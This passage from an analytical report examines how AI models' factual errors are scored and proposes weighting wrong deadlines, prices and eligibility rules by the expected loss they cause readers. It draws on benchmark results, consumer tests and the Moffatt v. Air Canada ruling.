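| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average of the 11 models and Kimi K2 the lowest. A minority of very poor answers pulled every model's average below its median. ChatGPT 5.2 averaged 0.81, but that doesn't mean a typical answer was 81% right. Its standard deviation was 0.33, about what it would be if 85% of its answers scored around 0.96 and the rest scored zero. Any scores of zero could be due to the model or the scoring program.

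The models almost never refused to answer. Even Kimi K2's refusal rate was only 1.4%, and some of the recorded refusals were actually valid answers, since a human check found that the classifier mislabelled about one valid answer in 150 as a refusal. Majithia and colleagues would like models to admit ignorance more often, because people may act on whatever answer they get.

All the models wrote more than the reference answers contained. When the researchers supplied three short sample answers to imitate, six models made fewer claims and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute, where some of the researchers work, describes this as a drop in factual accuracy. But the scores fell only slightly, and F1@K also drops when a shorter answer covers less of the reference.

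The scores for long answers are hard to reconcile with the scoring rule. Suppose a reference answer has 15 facts and a model's answer has 32 claims. To score 0.92, the model needs at least 27 supported claims. Either many of the claims repeat one another or the judge marks claims as supported when the reference doesn't contain them. Majithia and colleagues did notice repetition in Claude's answers. They also report that the judge's marks agreed well with human ones, but the judge is an 8-billion-parameter model, which is small for the task. If it is too lenient, it could also be accepting some wrong values.

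The formula counts every claim equally, however much harm an error could cause, so Answer B would still tend to score below Answer A. The paper warns that wrong information could have "severe, negative, likely invisible ramifications" for people who trust it. The dataset records each question's subject and each invented person's income, so another researcher could weight claims by consequence without writing new questions.

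The reference answers will also go out of date, as the researchers acknowledge. Once a threshold changes, a model will lose marks for giving the new figure instead of the old one. The researchers plan to update the dataset regularly.

### The Which? tests of consumer advice

In November 2025, Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. Perplexity came first with 71%, followed by Google's AI Overviews (70%), Gemini (69%), Copilot (68%), ChatGPT (64%) and Meta AI (55%). AI Overviews answered only 28 of the questions, so Which? adjusted its score.

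These percentages measure more than accuracy. Which? combined experts' ratings of each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes warning people to seek professional advice. It has published the separate ratings for another test, of five tools on 15 money questions. In that test, each tool's overall score matches the plain average of its five ratings, so accuracy counts for a fifth. ChatGPT, for example, got 58% for accuracy, 66% for clarity and 60% overall. With that weighting, a tool could in theory score 80% without being accurate at all, although experts would be unlikely to rate its answers as useful.

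Perplexity came first in the 40-question test but tied with ChatGPT for last in the 15-question one. Rankings from tests this small depend heavily on the choice of questions. The scores are also of limited use now, because the companies have since replaced many of the models tested in September 2025.

One test question was "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British account that shelters savings or investments from tax, and the annual allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't notice the error and gave advice that could lead someone to pay in too much, in breach of tax rules.

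Here the question contains the attribute error. An answer could accept the wrong allowance without repeating it, make only true statements about shares and savings, and score 100% for factual precision. To catch this, a grader would need a reference answer that included "the allowance is £20,000" as a vital fact. A wrong allowance is also much harder to notice than the well-known rumours that models refuted in the election study.

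AI Overviews and Meta AI left out a condition when they said that customers with slow broadband could leave any contract without a penalty. The right applies only if the provider has signed up to a voluntary code, so someone who acted on the advice might have to pay an exit fee. Meta AI also got the time limits and amounts for flight-delay compensation wrong.

Some harmful answers contained no wrong values. Asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to both the free government service and firms that charge high fees. A grader who checks only for wrong values would miss this, though the fees could cost the reader more than many wrong figures would.

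### Prices

A wrong fee is one of the simplest attribute errors to check, because an official page usually gives the right one. Di Tunno and Starr (2026), who work at the Department for Business and Trade, give an example in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*. Someone searches Google for the cost of setting up a charity, and an AI overview says £40 by post or £13 online. The fees for incorporating a company have been £124 and £100 since February 2026.

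Those fees apply only to a charity set up as a company, so the comparison holds only for that legal form. A better answer would have asked which legal form the person wanted or explained that the cost depends on it. For someone who wants a company, the online figure is £87 too low.

The consequence is probably mild, because the applicant will see the real fee before paying and can still back out. People discover many wrong prices this way at the checkout, whereas the reader of Answer A learns the right date only after it has passed. A wrong price does more damage if the reader has already made a commitment because of it, such as a non-refundable booking.

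Before AI summaries, the searcher would probably have opened the official page. Broome (2026), in a post that links to Di Tunno and Starr's, argues that with an overview at the top of the results, they will probably never open it. A searcher who skips the page loses one chance to catch the mistake.

One example can't show how often assistants get prices wrong, and independent evidence on shop prices seems to be scarce. The car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues tested a measurement, not a price.

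### Opening hours

There is even less evidence on opening hours. No independent study appears to have measured how often current assistants give the wrong hours for shops or public offices.

The nearest test covered other details of businesses, namely their services, contact details and staffing. *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a company called Searchable tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini more than 13,000 times on 165 London businesses. Searchable compared the answers with LinkedIn profiles and Companies House records, and found that the models described 93% of the businesses inaccurately.

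The share of answers that were wrong could be far lower than 93%. There were about 79 tests for each business. If one wrong answer was enough to count a business as misdescribed, and errors were independent, an error rate of just over 3% would produce the 93% figure. The references are also imperfect, because a firm may not keep its LinkedIn profile up to date. Neither source is a dependable record of opening hours, so testing those would require a different reference.

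A proper study would be fairly cheap. Researchers could choose a sample of offices and shops, ask several assistants when each one opens, and telephone to check the answers. They would need to include public holidays, when hours often change and an assistant is more likely to give the normal ones by mistake. They should also record the direction of each error, because someone wrongly told that an office is open makes a wasted journey, which matters more on the last day for handing in a form, while someone wrongly told that it is closed may not go at all.

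### Moffatt v. Air Canada

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, awarded damages for one attribute error in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada offers reduced bereavement fares, and according to the chatbot on its website, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline didn't actually accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim. The chatbot had named the right fare but given the wrong rule for when to claim it.

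Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, and so had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over the accuracy of its information, and that relying on that information was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

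The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal found that Moffatt had still acted reasonably, because Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay full price, which linked the wrong answer to the loss.

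The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. A grader could use the same method to find the cost of an error to one person who acted on it, but the expected loss also depends on how likely people are to act on the error. The ruling doesn't bind courts. The conversation also predates ChatGPT, so the case isn't evidence of how often today's assistants make such mistakes.

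People who rely on GOV.UK Chat are in a weaker position. Which? explains that they still owe any tax due and may face a penalty if they miss a deadline or pay the wrong amount. Wrong advice may bind the tax authority only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to meet this test, because the app repeatedly tells users to check the official guidance and links to it. A link to the correct rule didn't protect Air Canada from liability, but a link with a warning would probably leave a British taxpayer to bear the loss.

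## Scoring answers by expected loss

The damages in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* measured what one wrong answer had cost one customer. An expected-loss score estimates that cost in advance, averaged over everyone who might read the answer, including the many who come to no harm. It scores Answer A and Answer C differently because readers would act differently on the two wrong dates. Its main weakness is that it relies on estimates of how readers behave, and there is little evidence to base them on.

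### The formula

The score is based on two established ideas. The first, from decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty), is that information has practical value only if it could change what someone does. By the same reasoning, a false statement harms its reader only if it changes what they do. The second is cost-sensitive evaluation, which penalizes some mistakes more than others, so that missing a disease can count for more than a false alarm. Charles Elkan's 2001 paper *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* is a standard reference on it.

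The formula below combines these ideas for practical questions. It is a simple construction for the grant example, not a published metric:

Expected loss = chance that the error changes what the reader does × chance that the reader doesn't find out in time × cost

The first chance depends on how the reader's behaviour differs from what the same person would have done after a correct answer. Someone who would have missed the deadline anyway loses nothing because of Answer A. The second chance applies only to readers whose plans the error changed, who may check more or less than readers in general. The loss is whatever they can't recover afterwards.

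If an answer contains several errors, the grader adds up their expected losses, counting each loss only once. A person can lose the grant only once, even if the answer gets both the deadline and the income limit wrong. The formula doesn't include the number of claims, so padding an answer doesn't reduce the penalty for an error, and how a program splits the text into claims doesn't affect the score.

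### Scoring the grant example

The inputs here are invented. Suppose 10% of Answer A's readers would apply after 13 March because they think they have until 31 March. Of those, 70% don't discover the real date in time, and each loses £2,000. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.70 × £2,000, or £140 per reader.

Answer C does serious harm only to people who read it between 7 and 13 March, conclude that the grant has closed and give up. If they make up 2% of readers, and again 70% of them don't find out in time, the expected loss is £28. The founding year and the minister's name in Answer B don't affect anyone's plans.

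| Answer | Change their plans | Of those, don't find out in time | Cost | Expected loss | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: closing date too late | 10% | 70% | £2,000 | £140 | 95% |
| B: wrong founding year and minister | 0% | – | – | £0 | 90% |
| C: closing date too early | 2% | 70% | £2,000 | £28 | 95% |
| A with 20 more true background claims | 10% | 70% | £2,000 | £140 | 97.5% |

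Claim counting ranks A and C equally, above B. Expected loss ranks B first, then C, then A. Vital precision also ranks B first but can't separate A from C. A severity scale can separate them, but the expected-loss formula makes the grader write down the reasons.

The £140 is an average. Out of 1,000 people who read Answer A, 930 lose nothing and 70 lose £2,000 each.

### When the ranking changes

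A grader can test the result by changing one input at a time. Any of these changes would make two of the answers equally bad:

- Only 14% of the people misled by Answer A fail to find out in time, instead of 70%. A then matches C.
- 10% of Answer C's readers give up, instead of 2%. C then matches A.
- Hurrying costs every reader of Answer C an extra £112. C then matches A.
- One reader in 100 loses £2,800 because of Answer B, perhaps by printing a leaflet with the wrong minister's name. B then matches C.

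The first two are possible, and the last two seem unlikely for a page that mostly attracts applicants.

The date of the question matters more than any of these. Suppose everyone asks on 10 March. If 60% of Answer C's readers give up, 30% of Answer A's readers put off applying until after the real deadline, and 70% of each group don't discover the error in time, Answer C costs £840 per reader and Answer A costs £420, so their order reverses.

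By 20 March the grant has closed. Answer C's reader correctly concludes it is too late to apply, while Answer A's reader wastes time applying. A grader therefore needs to know when people ask, or at least assume a realistic spread of dates.

### Direction, thresholds and reversibility

The direction of an error also matters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that overstating a lift's capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student revise.

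Which direction of error is worse depends on the attribute. A deadline error is usually worse when it is too generous, but an eligibility limit error is usually worse when it is too strict. Suppose the grant's income limit is £30,000, and an answer gives it as £29,000, which is £1,000 too low. If 3% of readers earn between those two figures, and 70% of them don't find out that they qualify, the expected loss is £42. If the answer is £1,000 too high instead, people who earn between £30,000 and £31,000 apply and are refused. With the same percentages, and a wasted evening valued at £20, the expected loss is 42p.

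The loss also doesn't rise smoothly with the size of the error. Many people leave applications until the last day, so an answer that gives the closing date as 14 March, one day late, could do a lot of damage. If 4% of readers would apply on the 14th, the expected loss is £56, two-fifths of the loss from Answer A, whose date is wrong by 18 days. The loss changes even more abruptly at the £100,000 childcare limit.

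A grader can therefore estimate the first part of the formula by counting the people who fall between the true value and the stated one. Income surveys can provide that count for an eligibility limit, and a scheme's records of when applications arrive can provide it for a deadline.

An error costs less if the reader can undo its effects. If the grant office accepted late applications from half the people it would otherwise turn away, the average cost would fall to £1,000 and Answer A's expected loss to £70. If the scheme reopened the next year, most applicants would lose only a year's use of the money.

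The grader also has to say whose loss the score measures. If the scheme has a fixed budget, the £2,000 that one household misses may go to another. The applicant's loss is still £2,000, but the loss to the public could be much smaller.

### How often readers check

No published study appears to measure how often people act on a wrong deadline, price or eligibility rule from an AI system. There is more research on how often people check answers, but none of it gives the figure required for the formula.

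The most detailed recent experiment on whether people check a chatbot's answers is in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether someone checked depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. People were also more likely to agree with a wrong answer when the chatbot had a friendly style.

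The questions were trivia, such as which country has the most forest per person, and each was worth 10p. People might check more carefully when £2,000 is at stake. But if the choice to check is largely a habit, higher stakes may not change it for everyone.

A smaller study suggests that few readers open an answer's sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with that task, they hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references on every system. Engagement was highest on ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. In the survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people said they double-checked AI answers to a moderate degree, but not consistently.

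These findings make 70% a plausible guess for the share of readers who don't find out in time, but many other figures are plausible too. At 30%, Answer A's expected loss would be £60, and at 90% it would be £180. We can often compare two answers without knowing this share. If the people misled by A and by C are equally likely to check, A's expected loss is five times C's whatever the rate is.

### A benchmark with a cost for every question

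Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, come closest to testing models this way. Their benchmark, published in October, has 15,000 questions from existing collections on subjects such as medicine, law and coding. Half have answers, and half are questions a model should decline because, for example, they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. A response earns or loses points as follows:

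| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 |
| Refusal of a question that has no proper answer | +1 |
| Refusal of a question that has an answer | −2 |
| Wrong answer | −L, where L differs for each question |

To set L, the researchers showed LLM judges four questions at a time and asked them to pick the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. A statistical model turned these choices into a single scale, on which the median L is 2 and the highest is about 105. To test the scale, the researchers had 25 postgraduate students make the same kind of choice for 1,500 of the questions. The correlation between the human and LLM rankings was 0.71, which is reasonable agreement for such a subjective task.

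The researchers tested 20 models and summarised each one's points in a score called UtilityAUC, which runs from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). The "wrong" column in the table below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Correct, answerable questions | Wrong, answerable questions | Refused when it should | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 22% | 62% | 0.730 |
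| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 16% | 92% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61% | 13% | 90% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61% | 22% | 88% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% | 21% | 82% | 0.748 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of all 20 models but scored well below Gemini 3.6 Flash. Lei and colleagues also point out that the last three models have nearly the same accuracy but different UtilityAUC scores, which they present as support for weighting errors by their consequences.

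The main results can't show how much the individual penalties changed the ranking, because they don't include a version in which every error has the same penalty. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave far fewer wrong answers than Qwen3.5 Plus because it more often declined when it might have been wrong, so it would probably have ranked higher under equal penalties too.

The benchmark would also give Answers A and C the same penalty, because L is set for each question, whatever the wrong value. The judges had to assume that an ordinary adult relies on the answer, so L measures the harm to someone who acts on an error, not how many people would act on it.

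Other recent evaluations use coarser costs. *Not All Visual Tokens Are Equally Safe to Remove* (2026), a study of AI systems that read documents, sorts questions into high and low consequence by keyword. Its rubric treats wrong amounts, dates, counts and rates as high consequence if they feed into a decision or record, and wrong names and titles as low. An LLM judge using the rubric agreed with the keyword sorting on 145 of 200 questions. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives each test case a risk level from 1 to 5 and includes it in the final score.

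No AI company appears to have published an evaluation that scores factual errors by their consequences for readers. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, noted in April that OpenAI's guidance only ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. When evaluators do report a cost, it can be the price of running the model, as in *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

### Readers with more to lose

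A single figure for the harm an error causes hides large differences between readers. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much these differences matter for advice on health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions that any of these clients might ask. An LLM judge then rated each answer's safety on a seven-point scale, once without the client's profile and once with it. Like the expected-loss formula, the judge's instructions combined the likelihood of harm with its severity.

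The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability.

In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the client to the question so the models could adapt their advice. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose to nearly 4, but were still about a point below those from a judge that hadn't seen the client's profile. Kempermann and colleagues didn't compare the judge's ratings with those of human experts. The judge might also have marked answers down simply because a profile described someone in difficulty, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

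A grader can deal with this by calculating the loss separately for each group of readers. Suppose a quarter of the grant's readers have nobody to ask and never check anything online. If 16% of them would apply too late because of Answer A, and none find out in time, their expected loss is £320. If 8% of the other readers would apply too late, and half of those find out in time, their expected loss is £80. The average is still £140, but the first group loses four times as much per person as the second.

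A loss of £2,000 also matters more to a household on £12,000 a year than to one on £29,000. A grader could give more weight to losses by poorer people, or report each group's results separately and let readers of the evaluation decide how to weigh them.

### Who sets the weights

All these weights are value judgments, but so are equal weights. Evaluators should therefore publish the inputs, so that anyone who disagrees can change them, and report whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes.

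Lei and colleagues did this for the penalty on unnecessary refusals, recalculating their ranking of models with penalties from 0 to 64 instead of the usual 2. The order was nearly the same between 0.5 and 4, began to change noticeably at 8, and was substantially different at 16 and above. A tester can therefore use the published ranking if they think the penalty should be 1 or 3 points, but not if they think it should be 20.

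Weighting errors by consequence sometimes makes little difference. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested an AI system on 150 questions about building rules. Errors counted triple if they affected safety to life, double if they affected compliance and once otherwise. This changed the error rate by about 4%. It could have changed it by at most about 17%, because the average question already had a weight of about 2.6, close to the maximum of 3. Calculating that limit first shows whether the weights could affect the result at all. Expected losses can range from nothing to thousands of pounds, so they could change a ranking much more.

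Comparing costs can also help in deciding when a person should check an answer. *DATUM* (2026), a paper on checking language models' spatial reasoning, recalculates each method's total cost as the loss from a missed error rises from 1 to 200 times the cost of a manual review. When that loss is high enough, reviewing everything costs the least. In the grant example, suppose a member of staff can check a closing date for £2 before the assistant sends it to one reader. If an error like Answer A's has an expected loss of £140, the check is worthwhile when the chance of such an error is above about 1.4%.

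Some losses can be scored without converting them to money. A tester of election chatbots could report the expected number of lost votes per 1,000 readers, which avoids an argument about what a vote is worth in pounds. The tester would need to value a vote only if they wanted to add lost votes to some other kind of harm.

### Refusing and hedging

A model could reduce its expected loss to zero by never giving a date if the score counted only false statements, so the score must also count losses from missing information. Suppose an answer leaves out the closing date, 1% of readers would let the deadline pass as a result, and 70% of them don't find out in time. The omission then costs £14 per reader. Deleting the wrong date from Answer A reduces its loss from £140 to £14, and deleting the right one from Answer B raises its loss from zero to £14. If refusing the whole question led 3% of readers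 to give up on the grant, and again 70% of them didn't find out in time, the loss would be £42, which is more than Answer C's.

These figures also show how sure a model should be before it gives a date. If the model's chance of being right is p, and any mistake would be like Answer A's, giving the date has an expected loss of (1 − p) × £140, which is less than £14 only if p is above 90%. If any mistake would be like Answer C's, the model needs to be only 50% sure.

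#### Confidence targets

An earlier paper by Kalai and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proposes a general version of this rule. The tester picks a confidence target t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect this score if it answers:

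Expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The result is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9 points.

The grant figures fit this scheme. Compared with leaving the date out, a correct date saves £14. A wrong date like Answer A's costs £126 more than leaving it out, nine times the saving, so the target is 90%. A wrong date like Answer C's costs £14 more, the same as the saving, so the target is 50%.

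Kalai and colleagues accept that setting penalties by real-world harm might be ideal, but call it impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This objection is strong for a general benchmark like SimpleQA but weaker for a service like a grants assistant, whose developers know what people will ask and how much harm a missed deadline does.

In the 2026 paper, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with the scoring rule stated in each question. When the penalty for a wrong answer was the equivalent of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. These four clearly guessed too often, though newer models may do better.

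The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. For GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. But when the model was told that each error would lose 1 point, the safeguard raised its average score from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, even though it made the model more reliable.

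#### Telling the model what an error costs

A developer could also train a model with a penalty for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty teaches the model only one confidence threshold. Such a model would be equally cautious about a closing date and a founding year. The paper instead proposes training a model to follow whatever confidence target the user or developer states.

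Models are less dependable when they have to work out the stakes themselves. When Lei and colleagues reminded four models to consider the risk of a question before answering, the UtilityAUC of DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 0.606 to 0.749, but that of Qwen3.7 Plus rose only from 0.663 to 0.666. A simpler hint about refusing raised the Qwen model's score to 0.768. Telling models the stakes doesn't always solve the problem either. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) found that small models acted against their stated beliefs and changed those beliefs once they saw the payoffs.

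#### Warnings

A hedge such as "please check this date" should reduce the loss only if it makes people check. If a warning meant that 60% of the readers misled by Answer A found out in time, rather than 30%, the expected loss would fall from £140 to £80. If everyone ignored the warning, the loss would stay at £140.

Warnings also take up the time of people who received the right date. Suppose a warning makes an extra 30% of readers spend five minutes checking, and their time is valued at £15 an hour. The warning then costs about 38p per reader. If one date in 100 is wrong in the same way as Answer A's, the warning saves an average of 60p per reader, which is more than it costs. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, it saves just 6p. This is a reason to attach warnings only to the answers most likely to be wrong.

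### Rare errors need large tests

A model that seldom gives a wrong deadline can still cause large losses if many people use it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an error like Answer A's. The expected loss is 14p per reader, or £140,000 across a million readers.

A tester would need about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error, assuming errors occur independently (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.95). The election studies and the Which? tests were far too small, except for ISD's 2,400 answers, which come close.

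Spotting an error is also much easier than measuring how often errors occur. If a test of 3,000 answers found three serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. The estimated loss for a million readers would then range from about £29,000 to £409,000. False alarms from LLM judges would make the estimate even less certain.

A tester can reduce the work by concentrating on questions where a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose deadlines come up in 5% of real questions and account for all the serious errors. The error rate among deadline questions is then 2%, and testing 149 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. To estimate the overall loss, the tester multiplies the average loss on deadline questions by their share of real questions. Serious errors may also occur where nobody thought to look, such as a wrong closing date in an answer about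 how much the grant pays, so part of the test should still use a random sample of ordinary questions.

### Errors that every reader gets

The expected loss doesn't show whether an error reaches everyone who asks or only a few people. Two assistants might each answer 1,000 people about each of 100 grants. The first always gives the wrong closing date for one grant and the right date for the rest. The second gives a wrong date at random 1% of the time. Both give out 1,000 wrong dates, and if each wrong date has the same consequences as Answer A's, both assistants cause an expected loss of £140,000.

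The first assistant could leave one scheme with far fewer applicants than it should have, while the second takes a few applicants from each scheme. People may also find the first assistant's mistake harder to discover, because asking again in different words will usually expose a random error but not one that the assistant repeats every time.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) show in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that accuracy can hide this difference. They asked 16 open models the same multiple-choice questions several times, with changes such as reordering the options. Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy on a set of medical questions stayed close to 35%, but its choice changed at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its choice changed on only 31%. The models are old and the questions were all multiple choice, so the percentages don't apply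 to today's chatbots.

They also tested four automatic methods for detecting hallucinations, which were better at spotting inconsistent answers than false ones. A reader who asks twice, or software that does the same, could therefore miss a wrong date that the model repeats every time.

Asking a different chatbot may help, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. In the ISD election study, however, five of the six models gave the same outdated Arizona deadline, so a voter who compared two of them would probably have felt reassured.

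The two kinds of error also need different tests. Asking once about each of the 100 grants will certainly reveal the first assistant's mistake, but has only a 63% chance of revealing any of the second's. Repeating the questions, as Full Fact did, would reveal more of the second assistant's mistakes. The wording should vary too, even for assistants that look up official pages, because Ganesh and colleagues found that rewording a question could change which documents the system retrieved.
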